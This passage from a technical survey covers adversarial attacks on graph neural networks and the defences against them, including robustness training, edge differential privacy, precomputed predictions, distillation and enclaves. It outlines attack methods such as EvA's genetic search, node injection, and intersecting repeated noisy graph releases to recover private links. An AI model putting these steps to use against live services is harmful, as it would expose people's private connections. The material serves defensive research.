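$\hat{L}$ is the GCN's normalised adjacency matrix, so $\hat{L}^k H$ contains information that has travelled up to $k$ links. GPRGNN learns the weights $\gamma_k$ during training, whereas a GCN mixes a node's value with its neighbours' values in fixed proportions. If every weight except $\gamma_0$ is zero, GPRGNN's output does not depend on the links.

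With self-training and very strong attacks during training, GPRGNN was 82.0% accurate on Cora's clean graph. When the attacker could make as many changes as the graph had links, accuracy was still between 80.6% and 81.7%, depending on the attack. Gosch and colleagues explain that the model had memorised which pseudo-label went with which node's features. It still benefited from the clean links the first model had used to produce the pseudo-labels, but it no longer needed them to make predictions.

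An ordinary GCN can memorise training labels too. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) reports that a two-layer GCN could fit nearly all of its training nodes even when Cora's nodes were given random labels. But a GCN always uses a node's links, so its predictions still change when an attacker alters the node's neighbourhood.

### Results on nodes absent from training

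Gosch and colleagues repeated their experiments inductively, leaving the test nodes out of the training graph and adding them back for evaluation. The pseudo-labels then cover only unlabelled nodes outside the test set, so they can't reveal the test labels.

The table shows accuracy under the LR-BCD attack, which had a 25% budget for changing links, set in proportion to the number of links at the test nodes.

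| Graph | GCN, normal training | GPRGNN, normal training | GPRGNN, self-training only | GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3% | 50.8% | 63.7% | 70.1% |
| Cora | 47.9% | 61.7% | 67.6% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 57.0% | 65.5% | 74.4% |

The model in the last column was also slightly more accurate than the GCN on clean graphs, at 73.7%, 82.4% and 83.3%. On Squirrel, where linked nodes usually have different labels, clean accuracy fell slightly, from 40.0% with normal training to 37.8%, while accuracy under attack rose from 28.4% to 33.8%.

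Gosch and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a state-of-the-art defence. Adversarial training combined with self-training is, but their main comparison leaves out self-training alone, which they report separately. Self-training accounts for about half of GPRGNN's improvement on Cora-ML and about 70% on Citeseer and Cora, so it remains important even when it can't leak the test answers. The gain from adding adversarial training to self-training also depends on the architecture. On Citeseer, it was 6.4 percentage points for GPRGNN but only 1.7 for the GCN.

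### Limiting the changes around each node

Earlier attacks limited only the total number of changes in the graph. On Cora-ML, a budget of 5% allows hundreds of changes, while most nodes have fewer than three links. An attacker can therefore replace a node's entire neighbourhood, which makes it unclear whether the node's original label is still correct. For example, if every paper a document cites is now about medicine, "medicine" may be a reasonable prediction.

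LR-BCD also limits the number of changes at each node, usually to half its number of links, rounded down. It uses the model's gradients to score possible changes and makes the highest-scoring ones first, skipping any that would exceed the limit at either end. Because of the rounding, the attacker can't add or remove links at a node that has only one.

These limits also affect what a model learns from adversarial training. On a small social network, GPRGNN trained without them learned to ignore the links almost completely, because any neighbourhood might be fake. When trained with them, it became robust but still used the links. Before training, an operator therefore has to decide what an attacker could plausibly do. On Citeseer, the GPRGNN trained with per-node limits had an accuracy of 70.1% against attacks that respected them and 60.9% against attacks that did not. Training without the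 limits gave 68.5% and 64.3% respectively.

### A stronger attack

Testing with a particular attack can only overestimate robustness, since a better attack may exist, and *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) presents one. LR-BCD and its predecessor PR-BCD (which has no per-node limits) rely on gradients, which estimate the effect of a tiny change to one link. But adding or removing a link is a large change, and two changes together can have the opposite effect from each one alone.

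EvA uses a genetic algorithm instead:

1. The attacker generates many random lists of links to add or remove.
2. They run the model on each altered graph and measure its accuracy on the target nodes.
3. They keep the lists that reduce accuracy most and splice pairs of them together to make new ones.
4. They randomly replace some entries, choosing links that touch a target node the attack has not yet flipped, and repeat from step 2.

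The table shows a normally trained GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML in the inductive setting.

| Attack | Per-node limits? | Accuracy, 10% budget | Accuracy, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | No | 58.5% | 47.2% |
| EvA | No | 42.0% | 35.4% |
| LR-BCD | Yes | 64.4% | 57.4% |
| EvA | Yes | 56.1% | 52.9% |

EvA also beat the gradient attacks against adversarially trained models, so the accuracies that Gosch and colleagues reported are probably too high. Training against EvA itself made models only slightly more robust. With a budget of about 5%, EvA made many models less accurate than an ordinary neural network that ignores the links, so an operator who expected such an attack would do better to discard the graph.

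Akhondzadeh and colleagues chose the inductive setting for their main results because of the memorisation argument, but they also ran transductive tests. With a 15% budget in the transductive setting, EvA reduced the GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to 58.7%, slightly below the 60.5% reached by PR-BCD. In the inductive setting, EvA reduced accuracy to 37.7% and PR-BCD to 52.7%. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the difference between the settings, because these GCNs had no special defence. The number of target nodes may matter more, since a larger set gives the algorithm many more combinations to search.

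The attack needs the target nodes' true labels and a very large number of model runs on graphs that don't exist yet. An attacker could get those runs from an endpoint that accepts caller-supplied graphs or from a stolen copy of the model, but not from a service that reads its own stored graph. An attack designed on a stolen copy may work less well on the original.

A certificate doesn't depend on any particular attack. Gosch and colleagues used randomised smoothing, in which the operator runs the model on many randomly altered versions of the graph and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a few more changes to the graph can't overturn it. On Citeseer, the share of test nodes that were both correct and certified against three added links was 1.7% for a normal GCN, 44.1% for a normal GPRGNN and 69.1% for a GPRGNN trained with self-training and adversarial training. But the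 certificate applies to the graph the operator receives, which an attacker may already have altered. With a 5% budget, EvA could narrow the majority on so many nodes that certified accuracy fell below that of a network with no links.

### Adding nodes to cause errors

Attackers who can add nodes to a live graph to infer links can use the same access to change predictions.

Chen and colleagues prove that, in a simplified GNN with no nonlinear function, adding nodes can do at least as much damage as altering the existing graph, with no more changes. Instead of adding a link between two nodes, the attacker adds a new node connected to both, with features that have the same effect on the target. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more damage. In the toy graph, linking d to c raises d's output from 0 to 0.25. Giving d a new neighbour with feature 0.5 has the same effect, and a new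 neighbour with feature 1 raises d's output to 0.5.

Pushing the features this far makes the new node unlike its neighbours, which gives the operator a way to detect it. A defence that removes links between dissimilar nodes stopped most of the damage in the 2022 experiments. Chen and colleagues then added a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity. The resulting attack was weaker against undefended models but broke the defences that relied on similarity.

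Recent attacks reduce what the attacker needs or make the new nodes harder to spot:

- *JANUS* (2025) trains a generative model on the original graph so that the added nodes resemble real ones.
- *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) uses language models to write text for the added nodes. The attacker knows the labels of only a few test nodes and uses them to train a stand-in model.
- *PEANUT* (2026) needs the target's node embeddings but no stand-in model or repeated optimisation.
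- *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* uses only the target's prediction scores to learn which features and links to give a new node.

Transductive tests are especially misleading for attacks that add nodes. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 KDD Cup competition in which attackers added nodes to an academic graph. The defenders already had all the genuine nodes, so they could memorise them and treat any other node as an attack. That rule would not work on a live service, because it would also reject every new customer.

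### Which setting do benchmarks use?

Zheng and colleagues therefore made their benchmark inductive. Models train on trusted data, the test nodes stay hidden until after training, and all attacks are evasion attacks.

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) returned to the transductive setting in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, running more than 453,000 experiments covering both evasion and poisoning. They criticise earlier work for poorly tuned models and unrepresentative target nodes, but do not cite Gosch and colleagues or address memorisation.

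Because of this problem, their evasion results for defended models need more caution than their other results. The comparisons between attacks on undefended models should still be informative, because those models have not memorized the clean graph. The poisoning tests are also less affected, because the model trains on the altered graph, although the researchers did use the clean graph to choose settings such as the number of layers.

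On Chameleon, the GNNGuard defence removed every link in the graph, and no attack changed any of the model's predictions. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model classified correctly beforehand, so a model that ignores the graph gets a perfect robustness score even if its overall accuracy is poor.

### When refusing changes makes sense

Gosch and colleagues recommend that research on evasion use the inductive setting. This is convincing for comparing defences, because a transductive test can't distinguish a model that is robust to altered links from one that has memorised the answers. But if an operator's graph is fixed, memorising the answers is a good defence. For example, an archive of papers published before 2020 should not gain new citations between existing papers, so its operator can keep a verified copy and reject all later changes without losing accuracy or needing adversarial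 training.

Freezing the graph becomes a problem when the network changes. Chen and colleagues give the example of an academic network that gains papers every day, and a frozen model can't classify them. Predictions for existing nodes also go out of date. In fraud detection, the operator wants to catch an account that behaved normally until last week and then began paying known fraudsters, but a frozen graph wouldn't include those payments.

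Refreshing the graph periodically limits this drawback but makes the model vulnerable again. Any malicious links that have accumulated since the last refresh enter the new copy, and if the operator retrains on it, an evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack, which may be no less harmful. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, the Nettack attack, limited to a single change, caused errors on 27.8% of target nodes through evasion and 32.5% through poisoning, averaged over four undefended models and three graphs. Poisoning through links also remains a problem for newer models that process text. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), altering links reduced a baseline model's accuracy by up to 15.5% in relative terms, about twice as much as altering the nodes' text. The delay between refreshes does give the operator time to inspect changes before they take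 effect.

An operator could also freeze the links between existing nodes and accept only new nodes with their links. This would block attacks that rewire the old graph, but attackers could still add nodes, and the service would miss genuine new links between existing customers.

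## Differential privacy for edges, in training and at query time

Freezing a graph stops attackers from altering it but does not hide its links. An operator who wants to use those links without exposing them can add random noise, and differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. The protected record can be a link or a whole node.

Under edge differential privacy, two graphs count as adjacent if they differ by one link. A randomised procedure $M$ has the guarantee with strength $\varepsilon$ if, for every adjacent pair of graphs $A$ and $A'$ and every set of outputs $S$,

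$$P(M(A) \in S) \leq e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(A') \in S)$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, adding or removing one link can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.1. This limit rises to 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

Node differential privacy applies the same formula to graphs that differ by one node, together with its features, label and links. This guarantee is stronger and needs more noise, because one node may have hundreds of links. Edge differential privacy protects links one at a time, so ε = 1 for each link gives a person with ten links only ε = 10 for all ten together. It also does not protect features or labels. Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022), in *GAP*, consider it suitable only where that information is public or harmless. LinkTeller's setting is an example, since Bob already has the features and Alice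 only needs to hide the links.

### Why private training is not enough

An ordinary neural network doesn't read its training data after training, so private training is enough. A GNN with a stored graph reads the edges again for each query, so the operator has to protect the answers as well. Private training is enough for a GNN only if callers supply their own graphs.

### Adding noise to the graph once

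The simplest way to protect both the weights and the answers is to make a noisy copy of the graph, train on the copy and answer every query from it. LinkTeller (Wu et al.) tests two ways of making the copy.

EdgeRand, which they adapted from earlier work on clustering, treats each pair of nodes separately. With probability $s$, the operator ignores whether the pair is linked and decides by a fair coin toss. Otherwise the pair stays as it was. Each pair therefore flips, from linked to unlinked or the reverse, with probability $s/2$. The guarantee holds if keeping a pair's true state is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times as likely as flipping it:

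$$\frac{1 - s/2}{s/2} \leq e^{\varepsilon}, \quad \text{or} \quad s \geq \frac{2}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

At ε = 1, $s$ must be at least 0.538, so the operator flips about 27% of node pairs. Almost all pairs in a real graph are unlinked, so nearly every flip adds a link, and more than a quarter of all pairs end up linked in the noisy copy.

LapGraph avoids this by keeping the number of links roughly constant:

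1. The operator uses a small part of ε to make a noisy count of the real links.
2. They add noise from a Laplace distribution to every entry of the adjacency matrix.
3. They turn the largest entries into links, as many as the noisy count allows, and set the rest to zero.

Cora has 5,429 links among about 3.67 million pairs of nodes. The table gives the average numbers of real and fake links that each method would leave in its graph, calculated from the definitions above and ignoring the small part of ε that LapGraph uses to count links.

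| ε | EdgeRand, real links | EdgeRand, fake links | LapGraph, real links | LapGraph, fake links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,970 | 984,000 | 22 | 5,410 |
| 5 | 5,390 | 24,500 | 980 | 4,450 |
| 8 | 5,430 | 1,230 | 4,140 | 1,290 |
| 10 | 5,430 | 170 | 4,950 | 480 |

At ε = 1, EdgeRand makes the graph about 180 times as dense, while LapGraph keeps the density but loses almost all the real links. Because of EdgeRand's added density, Wu and colleagues ran out of memory on an 11 GB graphics card when they used it on Flickr at ε = 4 and below.

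Once the noisy copy exists, the operator uses it instead of the real links for both training and prediction. No computation on a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee, so callers can send unlimited queries without reducing privacy further. Even if LinkTeller worked perfectly, the attacker would recover only the copy. With EdgeRand at ε = 5 on Cora, about 18% of the links in that copy would be real.

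### What ε implies for an attacker's precision

Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker's precision is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon} \cdot k$$

where $k$ is the density of links among the nodes under attack. If 1% of pairs are linked, ε = ln 2 (about 0.69) limits precision to 2%, twice the rate of random guessing. At ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, which is no limit at all.

The definition also gives a slightly tighter limit, because it restricts how far an attacker's odds can move. At a density of 1%, the odds that a random pair is linked are 1 to 99. At ε = 5, they can rise to at most 148 to 99, for a precision of 60%. At ε = 10, the limit on precision is 99.6%.

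Both limits use the density as the attacker's starting point, but an attacker who knows the nodes' features can often guess edges more accurately than that before sending any query. In Cora, for example, two papers with similar wording are more likely than average to be linked. The attacker's precision can therefore exceed $e^\varepsilon k$ even though the guarantee holds.

The proof also assumes that Alice draws the graph uniformly at random from all possible graphs, which makes the links independent. Links in a social network are dependent, since two people with many friends in common are more likely to be friends. Weak evidence about many surrounding links can therefore add up to strong evidence about one link.

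### Testing noisy graphs against the attacks

The formal limit is loose, so a noisy graph might resist real attacks even at values of ε where the limit guarantees little protection. Wu and colleagues tested LinkTeller at each whole value of ε from 1 to 10. Its F1 score was almost zero at the lowest values and close to its score against an unprotected model at the highest. They conclude that neither method reliably stops the attack above ε = 5.

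To be worth using, a protected model should also beat an ordinary neural network that ignores the links, because that network already has perfect edge privacy. On Twitch-RU at ε = 7, the protected GCN beat that network, and LinkTeller did relatively badly, especially on nodes with few links. On most of the graphs, however, the links improved accuracy only a little, and almost any noise that stopped the attack reduced accuracy by more than that. On PPI, the network without links beat even the unprotected GCN, so an operator would do better to leave the links out.

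The noise protected well-connected nodes less. EdgeRand gives every node about the same number of fake links, which would be 18 at ε = 5 on Cora. These would outnumber the real links of a paper that has three, but not of one that has 100. Accuracy did not fall faster for nodes with few links, so their extra protection does not seem to have reduced their accuracy further.

Song and colleagues got a more pessimistic result on LastFM. Their magnitude-based attack did poorly below ε = 6 but worked at ε = 8 and above, roughly where the protected models began to beat a network without links. They could not run EdgeRand below ε = 5, again for lack of memory. Their attack's signal travels a longer path than LinkTeller's and so picks up more noise, but at high ε the two attacks performed about equally well. Their direction-based attack on a changing graph, with noise added to the latest snapshot,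 also remained effective in the range where the model was useful.

The calculation for Cora suggests why useful models tend to be vulnerable. Below ε = 5, most links in either noisy copy are fake, which harms both the model and the attacker, but by ε = 8 most are real, which helps both.

The results differ for the 2024 attack on services with caller-supplied graphs, because the noise can affect that attack's queries only through training. EdgeRand brought the attack close to random guessing only when it had also made the model useless, and on DBLP it failed to do so even then. LapGraph weakened the attack sharply on the two Amazon graphs, but on the other four it substantially reduced the model's accuracy and barely weakened the attack.

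This result is consistent with the guarantee, which limits only what an attacker can learn from the presence of a particular link. If an attacker had no other information, the guarantee would limit AUC to $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, or 0.73 at ε = 1. Without noise, the same attack had scored between 0.81 and 0.87 against GraphSAGE on those four graphs. If its score against the GCNs in this test started at a similar level and barely fell as ε decreased to 1, much of its success must have come from something other than the training links. That supports the view that the attack relies heavily on class similarity, which noise in the training graph can't remove.

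### Adding noise to each sum

A noisy copy of the graph has to hide whether each pair of nodes is connected. Facebook's 2005 network of students at the University of Illinois, one of the datasets in *GAP*, has 26,406 nodes and therefore about 349 million pairs. GAP instead adds noise to the sums that message passing produces. With 16 numbers per node, it adds noise to about 422,000 numbers per hop.

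GAP has three parts, and only the second reads the links:

1. The operator trains an encoder, an ordinary neural network that compresses each node's features into a short vector. They scale every vector to length 1.
2. For each node, they add up its neighbours' vectors, add Gaussian noise to every entry and scale the result back to length 1. They repeat this on the noisy vectors for each further hop, up to $K$ hops.
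3. They train a classifier on each node's own vector and its noisy sums.

Because every vector has length 1, removing one link changes one node's sum by at most 1, and the operator can choose the noise to hide a change of that size. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the whole procedure satisfies edge differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon = \frac{K}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\sqrt{2K\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

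where $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. The number of training steps does not appear in the formula, because the operator computes the noisy sums once and reuses them throughout training. (The proof covers links with a direction. A mutual friendship affects two sums, so hiding it at the same ε takes about 1.4 times as much noise.)

With two hops, ε = 4 and δ equal to one in ten million, the formula gives $\sigma$ of about 2.1. Over 16 entries, the noise has a typical length of 8.5. A node with five neighbours has a sum of length at most 5, so the noise obscures it, but 200 similar neighbours produce a sum much longer than the noise. GAP therefore works best on well-connected graphs. The encoder also limits the noise by reducing the number of entries it is added to. Facebook's nodes have 501 features, and adding noise with the same $\sigma$ to all of them would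 make the noise more than five times as long. At ε = 1, removing the encoder lowered accuracy on Facebook by about 20 percentage points.

For node privacy, the operator also limits each node to $D$ neighbours and trains the encoder and classifier with noise. To keep the same level of protection, the operator must add $\sqrt{D}$ times as much noise to the sums, or ten times as much when $D = 100$.

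The table shows test accuracy in 2022. The noisy-graph method is GraphSAGE trained with a variant of EdgeRand that adds fewer links.

| Method | What it protects | ε | Facebook | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP without noise | Nothing | None | 80.0% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
| GAP | Links | 4 | 76.3% | 98.7% | 83.8% |
| Noisy graph | Links | 4 | 50.4% | 84.6% | 68.3% |
| Network without links | Links | 0 | 50.8% | 82.4% | 71.1% |
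| GAP | Nodes | 8 | 63.2% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| Network without links, private training | Nodes | 8 | 50.2% | 81.5% | 73.6% |

When protecting links, GAP beats the better of its two rivals by 13 to 26 points. On Facebook and Amazon, using the noisy graph is worse than using no graph, which agrees with the results of Wu and colleagues and of Song and colleagues at similar values of ε. GAP loses the most accuracy on Amazon, where nodes have the fewest links.

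This is the most encouraging accuracy result for a noise defence here, but there is less evidence on how well GAP resists attacks. Sajadmanesh and colleagues tested only membership inference, against the version with node privacy. On Facebook, noise at ε = 16 cut that attack's AUC from 0.82 to 0.53. Their attack was a classifier on posteriors, and a stronger method has since beaten attacks of that type. Song and colleagues left GAP out of their tests because it requires its own model design. At ε = 4, GAP's formal guarantee is about as loose as a noisy graph's, so an operator can't assume that GAP would stop LinkTeller without testing it.

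### When new nodes arrive

In the transductive setting, querying GAP causes no further privacy loss, because the classifier reuses the noisy sums that the operator computed for every node, including the unlabelled ones, before training.

Sajadmanesh and colleagues say that inductive inference also adds no privacy loss, but their argument covers only a test graph that shares no links with the training graph. The operator must add noise to the test graph's sums, which protects its links at the same ε and reveals nothing more about the training graph's links. They did not test this case, and they leave graphs that change over time to future work.

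A growing network doesn't meet the condition. If the operator recomputes all the sums every week, a friendship that lasts a year contributes to 52 noisy releases, and each one weakens its protection. Under GAP's formula, ε in the example above rises from 4 to about 39. Keeping the total at 4 would take about 7.2 times as much noise in every release.

Repeated releases weaken noisy graphs in the same way, and an attacker can combine them with a simple comparison. Suppose an operator applies EdgeRand to Cora twice, with fresh noise at ε = 5 each time, and an attacker reconstructs both copies. About 18% of the links in either copy are real. If the attacker keeps only the links that appear in both, about 5,360 real links and 160 fake ones remain, which raises precision to 97%. The two releases together have ε = 10. Unlimited queries add no privacy loss only as long as the operator keeps using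 the same copy.

This problem affects the defence that Zari and colleagues proposed in 2023 against their own attack, NILS. The attack attaches a new node to a victim and checks whose predictions change. They define one-node-one-edge privacy, which applies the differential privacy formula to two graphs when one has an extra node with a single link. The attacker already knows about the added node, but the guarantee limits how much that node can change the predictions, and NILS relies on that change. Ordinary node privacy would also limit it, but would add more noise than necessary because it allows for a node with many links. LapGraph satisfies one-node-one-edge privacy without modification, because if the operator pads the smaller adjacency matrix with zeros, the two matrices differ by a single link, as they do under edge privacy.

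Zari and colleagues applied LapGraph again after each injection. The fresh noise changes the predictions for all nodes between the attacker's two measurements, so the effect of the new node is hard to find. They report that this made the attack 71.9% less effective on average, for a utility loss of about 3.2%. These averages understate the trade-off, because the attack's F1 was close to zero only at small ε, while the model came close to its normal performance only at ε = 7 or more. Even so, the attack's F1 was about 0.4 or less at every ε they tested, compared with 0.97 or more without the defence. LinkTeller did much better against LapGraph at high ε, but its queries were all answered from a single noisy copy of the graph.

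The fresh noise also helps an attacker who repeats the injection, because each injection makes the operator release another noisy copy of the same links, and the attacker could average the results until the noise cancels out. A single comparison at ε = 7 already involves two releases, with a combined ε of 14. Zari and colleagues acknowledge that the privacy loss accumulates, but they did not test an attacker who exploits it.

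An operator could avoid the repeated privacy loss by keeping the old noise. With EdgeRand, they would randomise only the pairs that include the new node. With GAP, they would compute noisy sums only for the new node, using its neighbours' existing noisy vectors. No new release would then depend on the old links. With GAP, this would also defeat NILS, because adding a node would not change any existing node's prediction.

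The drawback is that existing nodes' predictions would stop reflecting new activity around them. New links between existing nodes are even harder to handle. If the operator redraws the noise only for pairs that have changed, an attacker who sees which answers changed can tell where the new links are. Redrawing the noise for every pair uses more of the privacy budget each time, so the operator has to decide in advance how many refreshes the total ε must cover.

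## Keeping the graph out of reach of queries

An operator can also keep the links exact and change how the service handles queries. LinkTeller and the injection attacks work because the service runs the model over the real links after the attacker has changed part of the input. Several defences remove that step or hide it from the caller.

### Predictions computed in advance

The simplest approach is to run the GNN over the whole graph, store each node's posterior and answer queries by looking them up, as Neptune ML does in transductive mode. The caller then can't probe the graph by changing node features. In the four-node example, b's stored output stays at 0.5 whatever features the caller sends for a.

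But the service still computes the stored posteriors from the real links. The similarity attacks of He and colleagues need each posterior only once, so it doesn't matter when the service computed it. Anyone who can look up all four nodes still gets 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

An operator can alter the posteriors before storing them. *GRID* calculates noise that makes linked nodes look about as similar as nodes three links apart, without changing any node's predicted class. It adds noise only to a set of "core" nodes that includes at least one end of every link. On Pubmed, this set contained 3,201 of the 19,717 nodes, and the calculation took just under two hours, compared with more than 12 hours when every node received noise. With a limit of 0.4 on the total change to each posterior, the AUC of the no-knowledge attack on Citeseer fell from 0.94 to 0.69. The noise covers only nodes in the training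 graph, so a new node has no protection until the operator repeats the calculation.

An attacker who can edit the stored graph can also exploit refreshes of the stored predictions by making a change, waiting for the refresh and comparing the new answers with the old ones. At one node per weekly refresh, testing 500 nodes as LinkTeller does would take almost ten years. But the attack that Song and colleagues designed for changing graphs needs at most 15 measurements, or about 15 weeks, and allows for other people's changes arriving at the same time.

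The main drawback of stored predictions is that they go out of date. A new node has no prediction until the next refresh, so this approach suits a transductive service, or an inductive one whose users can wait.

### Distilling the GNN into a model without a graph

To answer for new nodes immediately without reading any links, an operator can use distillation, which trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Graph-less Neural Networks*, used a GNN as the teacher and an ordinary neural network as the student. The teacher runs on the full graph and produces a posterior $z_v$ for every node. The student reads only each node's own features and learns to minimise

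$$\lambda \sum_{v \in V_L} \ell_{\text{label}}(\hat{y}_v, y_v) + (1-\lambda) \sum_{v \in V} \ell_{\text{teacher}}(\hat{y}_v, z_v)$$

where $\hat{y}_v$ is the student's posterior, $y_v$ is the true label, $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $V$ is the set of all training nodes, and $\lambda$ balances the two goals. The operator then deploys only the student.

*Distilling Graph Geometry* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the team's own newer one, G²MLP. G²MLP's training puts more weight on matching the teacher's predictions where linked nodes have dissimilar neighbourhoods, and more weight on matching the teacher's internal values in dense regions. The table shows accuracy on existing nodes, whose features and links were available in training, and on new nodes, which were absent from training.

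| Graph | Plain network, existing / new | Graph-less, existing / new | G²MLP, existing / new | GNN teacher, existing / new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 59.1% / 59.4% | 79.0% / 73.2% | 80.7% / 75.9% | 79.2% / 81.0% |
| Citeseer | 58.3% / 59.3% | 69.2% / 68.5% | 71.6% / 71.9% | 67.8% / 69.1% |
| Pubmed | 68.4% / 68.3% | 74.7% / 74.5% | 77.5% / 77.3% | 74.7% / 75.1% |
| Amazon computers | 67.6% / 67.7% | 82.6% / 80.3% | 84.7% / 82.7% | 82.7% / 82.8% |
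| Amazon photo | 77.3% / 77.4% | 91.8% / 89.5% | 93.0% / 90.6% | 90.4% / 90.6% |
| Ogbn-arxiv | 55.4% / 55.3% | 64.6% / 59.0% | 64.9% / 59.8% | 70.7% / 70.7% |

On existing nodes, both students roughly match or beat their teacher on every graph except Ogbn-arxiv. On new nodes, G²MLP is still about 5 points behind on Cora and 11 on Ogbn-arxiv.

The student may do well on existing nodes partly because it has memorised the teacher's outputs for them. It trains on the outputs for all existing nodes, including those that researchers later use to test it. In the four-node example, b and d both have feature 0, but the teacher's outputs for them are 0.5 and 0. A student that takes only features as input must give both nodes the same output, and 0.25 minimises its squared error. But each paper in Cora has 1,433 features, so few papers have identical features and the student can learn the teacher's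 output for each one. When Zhang and colleagues made the student's hidden layers four times as wide, it matched the teacher on Ogbn-arxiv in the transductive test. On new nodes it reached only 60.5%, against the teacher's 70.6%.

Later methods have improved the students, sometimes by giving them graph information again. *VQGraph* (2023) reported 76.1% accuracy on Citeseer in the transductive setting, against 70.5% for an ordinary GNN. NOSMOG gives the student an extra input describing each node's position in the graph. In tests by Chen and colleagues on Ogbn-arxiv, NOSMOG reached 69.7%, while G²MLP reached 64.6% without such an input and 71.5% with a similar one. The operator has to compute that input from the real links, so gaining the extra accuracy means using the graph again.

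Distillation works in both settings and makes the service much faster. In 2021, predictions for ten Ogbn-arxiv nodes took 3.3 milliseconds with a student and 489 with a GNN. How much accuracy the student loses depends on how well a node's features predict its label. In the extreme case described by Zhang and colleagues, the label depends only on links, such as a node's number of neighbours, and a student that uses only features cannot learn it. A student trained to detect fraud would have similar trouble with an account that has ordinary features but sends money to known fraudsters.

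### Does the student still reveal links?

A distilled student stops LinkTeller because changing one node's features can't affect the student's answer for another node, so the influence between every pair is zero. Wu and colleagues, who designed LinkTeller, acknowledge that it can't measure influence when a model answers for each node separately. Adding nodes to the live graph doesn't change the student's answers either, unless the operator retrains.

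The student's posteriors may still be similar for linked nodes, because it learned them from a GNN. Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity, although they were studying accuracy, not privacy. Their measure, which they call cut loss, is

$$\frac{\sum_{u,v} A_{uv}\, \hat{y}_u \cdot \hat{y}_v}{\sum_v d_v\, \hat{y}_v \cdot \hat{y}_v}$$

where $A_{uv}$ is 1 if $u$ and $v$ are linked and $d_v$ is the number of neighbours of $v$. It is close to 1 when linked nodes have similar posteriors. Averaged over five graphs, it was 0.92 for the GNN, 0.76 for a plain network and 0.90 for the student. The student therefore acquired about 85% of the extra agreement between linked nodes that the GNN had.

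This suggests, but doesn't prove, that similarity attacks would still work, because the measure ignores unlinked pairs. A model that gave every node the same posterior would score 1 while revealing nothing. There seems to be no published test of link inference against a distilled student. A good test would compare the student with a plain network trained on the same features, since some links are easy to guess from features alone.

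Chen and colleagues trained students to rank possible links. On Cora, G²MLP had an AUC of 0.84 on held-out links, above its teacher's 0.81. Unlike a distilled node classifier, these students trained directly on examples of links, so the result shows only that a network without a graph can predict links well when trained to do so.

Research on other kinds of models gives some reason for caution about distillation, although none of the studies described here tested links. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, used membership inference and found that distillation alone gave limited privacy, even though a student learns about the private data only through its teacher. Their attacks could succeed without querying the model on any training record, by using inputs whose predictions those records strongly influenced. In later work on language models, *On Membership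 Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found no consistent difference in vulnerability between teachers and students, and Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, showed that a student can expose records that only its teacher received.

How well the links are protected also depends on who trains the student. In *Edge-free but Structure-aware* (2023), one group trains the GNN and gives a second group the node features and the GNN's outputs, but not the links, partly for privacy. The second group then trains the student. This protects the links better from the student's later users than from the second group, because the second group receives the features and outputs for every node. He and colleagues' attacker uses the same information when it has features but no known links.

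### Trusted hardware

Some companies run models on their customers' own devices, for example to recommend products. A GNN also needs the graph on the device, and whoever controls the device could normally copy the links from memory. A trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, is a protected part of a processor whose contents even the operating system can't read. Enclaves can be too small for the whole model and graph. The Intel hardware used in *Graph in the Vault* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had only 96 MB available.

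Their system, GNNVault, therefore splits the model in two:

1. The operator builds a substitute graph by linking each node to the two others with the most similar features.
2. The operator trains a large GNN, the "backbone", on the substitute graph.
3. The operator freezes the backbone and trains a small GNN, the "rectifier", to correct its results using the real links.
4. The backbone and substitute graph go in ordinary memory, and the rectifier and real links go in the enclave.

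Data passes from the backbone into the enclave, and only the predicted class comes out. On Cora, the backbone alone was 60.2% accurate, the full system 78.8% and an ordinary GNN 80.4%. In tests on graphs with up to about 490,000 links, the enclave needed at most 41.6 MB of memory. A graph with hundreds of millions of links would not fit in a 96 MB enclave, although newer server processors support much larger ones.

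No single design had both the lowest overhead and the smallest loss of accuracy, although the paper's introduction describes the overhead as low and the loss as less than 2%. The most accurate design overall, which corrects the backbone's results layer by layer, kept the loss below 2 percentage points on all six graphs. The fastest design, which passes only the backbone's final layer to the enclave, lost 2.2 points on Cora and still took 52% to 131% longer than an unprotected GNN.

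Ding and colleagues tested GNNVault by running similarity attacks on everything outside the enclave. Using cosine similarity on Cora, the attack's AUC was 0.97 against an unprotected GNN, 0.77 against GNNVault and 0.75 against a network that ignored the links. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because the backbone never trained on the real links, so an attacker can't infer more about them from its values than from the features.

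The test left out the labels that the enclave outputs, which depend on the real links. The attacker can also run the backbone and compare its predictions with these labels. On Cora, the two must disagree on at least 18.6% of test nodes, because their accuracies differ by that much. If the enclave changes a node's predicted class, the node's real neighbours probably belong to the new class.

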